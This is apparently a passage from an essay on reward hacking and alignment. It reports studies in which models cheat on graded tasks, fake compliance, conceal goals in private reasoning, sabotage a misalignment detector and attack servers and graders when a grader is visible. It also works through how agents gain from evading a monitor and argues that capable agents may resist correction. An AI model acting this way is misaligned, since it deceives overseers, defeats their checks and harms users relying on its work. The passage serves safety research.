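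Anthropic reported a similar effect from reward hacking that November. Its researchers gave a pretrained model tips on cheating for reward, then continued its training on real programming tasks. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model learned to cheat, as expected, but also began to consider harmful goals and to fake compliance with safety rules, although nobody had trained it to deceive. When someone asked about its goals, it reasoned in private that it should conceal its wish to hack Anthropic's servers. It also tried to sabotage the study by writing a weakened version of a tool for detecting misalignment. Further training on human feedback fixed its behaviour in chats but not in programming.

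The researchers then told the model during training that cheating was allowed. This sharply reduced misconduct elsewhere, while strict warnings against cheating made it much worse. They argue that a model learns it is the sort of system that breaks rules when it cheats against instructions, but not when it cheats with permission. Anthropic uses this method, known as *inoculation prompting*, in training Claude, as a backstop in case some hacks go undetected.

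This study is the best support for the argument that gaps in a reward are dangerous, because a small fault in the reward led to much larger faults in the model's behaviour. It also weakens the argument, because a change of wording limited the damage without closing the gap. Faking tests still harms a user who wants working code, even if the model was told it could fake them.

Hacker-Opus, by contrast, carried out unauthorised attacks when Qi and colleagues placed it in simulations of recent incidents, including the Hugging Face intrusion. In one, it attacked the server that supplied its software packages, stole credentials, and tried to take over the grader. In another, it saw notes from an earlier agent that had thought about uploading a malicious dataset to Hugging Face but stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus concluded that the site appeared to be real and attacked it to get the answer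 key. Before it was trained on hackable environments, the same model never carried out an unauthorised attack.

Hacker-Opus appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader, or when no misconduct would earn a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current task. Astral Codex Ten adds that it refused to help a user with a terrorist plot, but the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and showing it a grader.

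| | Anthropic, November 2025 | Qi and colleagues, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the cheating | Hints about hacks, then training in programming environments | Training in 80 environments known to be hackable |
| Misconduct in graded tasks | Yes | Yes, including simulated cyberattacks |
| Misconduct elsewhere | Deception about its goals, sabotage of research | Little, unless the task looked graded |
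| Effect on the argument | A gap in a reward can corrupt general conduct | A gap in a reward can produce reward-seeking in some settings |

Nobody has a tested explanation for the difference. Astral Codex Ten suggests that a model may see hacking a grader as serving a good cause, passing its training, and so need not see itself as a villain. That would fit the effect of permission in the earlier study. In Evans's work, too, insecure code requested for a cybersecurity class did not have the same corrupting effect.

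The pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist draws another distinction, between reflexes and goal-seeking. A habit such as a clickbait writing style takes no planning, and it carries over from training to everyday use even when users object. An attack on a server takes many steps and makes sense only as a means to a particular goal, so a model would not attempt it where it served no purpose. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, puts more weight on the type of grader. Models can hack an automatic checker but can only flatter or mislead a grader that applies a rubric, and he thinks they correctly see people as more like the rubric grader.

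If Schulman is right, ordinary users should see subtler misconduct. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports something like this from early 2026. Models often aimed for apparent success, and they seemed barely to try on very hard-to-check tasks, such as conceptual writing. The report traces much of the problem to training incentives, although it suggests separate causes for the lack of effort. So even if the worst behaviour were confined to graded tasks, some work would still look better than it is.

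Graded tasks also can't be safely separated from ordinary work, because people evaluate AI systems at work too. An agent that sees a performance dashboard might reasonably conclude that it is being graded. The researchers' own experiment supports this concern, since a visible grader was enough to change the model's conduct.

### Whether corrections can keep pace

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem assumes that an optimiser can change each feature of the world freely, within its resource limits. One reply is that the theorem is correct but real systems lack this freedom, because an agent chooses actions and each action affects many features at once. A weak recommender can raise revenue only by finding videos that people enjoy, which also improves their well-being. Only a more capable system can discover how to keep people watching videos that make them miserable.

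On this view, an imperfect proxy still gives good results if its error is within a margin set by the system's level of ability. The margin shrinks as systems find ways to separate features that used to vary together. The theorem also assumes that the proxy is fixed. If a system learns its proxy from people, greater ability can also make the proxy more accurate, so the outcome depends on whether the proxy's error shrinks fast enough to stay within the margin.

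A learned proxy can improve with each generation of models and still become less safe, if the margin shrinks faster than the proxy's error. Suppose the margin halves each generation, while the error starts at a quarter of the margin and falls by 40% each time. The error then grows by a fifth per generation relative to the margin, and exceeds it in the eighth. If the error fell by 60% each time, the proxy would keep getting safer indefinitely. The reply leaves open which case is closer to the truth, and its critics say that a safe outcome requires more things to go right. It is still useful because it turns a dispute about a theorem into one about rates that people could try to measure.

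Some work on training suggests that the error can fall quickly. Kutasov and colleagues compared several kinds of training data for Claude Sonnet 4, using three tests in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, with well-behaved answers | 30 million | 15% |
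| Similar dilemmas, with answers that also reason about ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations advising a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | 1% or less |

The last row is the most encouraging. In those conversations, a person faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, so the data was quite unlike the tests. Training on them still worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that resembled the tests, and gave better results in a broader audit. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should act and why. Without this rewriting, the misconduct rate was 19%.

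Training directly on dilemmas like those in the tests improved the model's test scores but not its results in separate audits, so the tests became a worse measure of its conduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such documents survived later reinforcement learning, but Kutasov and colleagues chose environments for that stage that aimed to make the model harmless. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it, which is the situation Qi and colleagues created.

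Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, is less optimistic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues offer some support for this. Even after training on the constitution, their models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. These experiments mostly used small and medium-sized models, and the researchers have no systematic evidence of how the methods work at larger scales. The evidence so far suggests that good training can carry over to new situations, but that developers cannot yet predict when it will.

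### When more training makes the model less safe

Baum argues that under present methods, correction may fall behind because of the training itself. Consider an agent that earns a reward for completing a task and a penalty if a monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose it succeeds 30% of the time within the rules and 80% of the time by breaking them. Success is worth 1 point, the penalty is 2 points, and the monitor catches a fraction *d* of violations. Following the rules earns 0.3 on average, and breaking them earns

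0.8 − 2*d*.

The agent scores higher by breaking the rules whenever *d* is below 25%. A monitor that catches 40% of violations therefore gives it reason to obey at first. If the agent then learns to hide violations better and *d* falls to 10%, a violation scores 0.6, twice as much as obedience. Raising the penalty to 10 points restores the incentive to obey, but only while *d* stays above 5%.

The same incentives can favour motivated reasoning, even if no one grades the reasoning. When a violation goes undetected and earns a reward, training strengthens both the action and the thoughts that led to it, including any convenient argument that the rule did not apply. Separate safety training may not help much, because a model that can distinguish it from the other training can learn to respect rules only during safety training. Hacker-Opus fits this description closely, since it behaved well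 except where it saw a grader.

Baum's analysis identifies what the reward favours, but training may not produce it. According to TechRadar, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat less often than earlier ones on Gray Swan's benchmark, so more training does not always mean more misconduct. It is hard to tell how much of that improvement is real, because Qi and colleagues say that ordinary behavioural tests would hardly have revealed that anything was wrong with Hacker-Opus. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

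This bears on the strongest argument for optimism, which is that developers can learn from their mistakes. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer that safeguards can evolve step by step along with the models. Garriga-Alonso argues that people can fail at alignment many times and still be all right, because progress has been smooth and no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage. The programme director David Dalrymple cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. But developers can learn from failures only if they notice them and can recover from every one. All three made their judgements before the events of July 2026, which are evidence on both sides. Developers found the fault and studied it, but OpenAI recognised the intrusion only after it was over.

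Many people who expect the problem to get harder think well of today's models. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". Its author would find it hard to choose between trusting the considered values of Claude 3 Opus and those of an average person. But we can't infer from the good behaviour of current models how quickly the margin of error will shrink.

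Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need a principled limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI. They argue that nobody can locate in advance the point at which optimising a proxy starts to do harm, because that would require a mathematical description of what people want. Beyond that point, they expect capable agents to resist correction, since staying on and keeping their freedom to act would help them score well on almost any objective.

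Part of Maier and colleagues' argument goes further than the evidence. The results on Goodhart's law that they rely on show that harm depends on how errors are distributed. They infer from the complexity of human preferences that the bad case is a plausible default, but this is a judgement they haven't proved. People can also notice a decline without writing down true utility, though not always in time. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the size of the model, but there is no obvious way to decide how large the margin should be without knowing where the danger point is.
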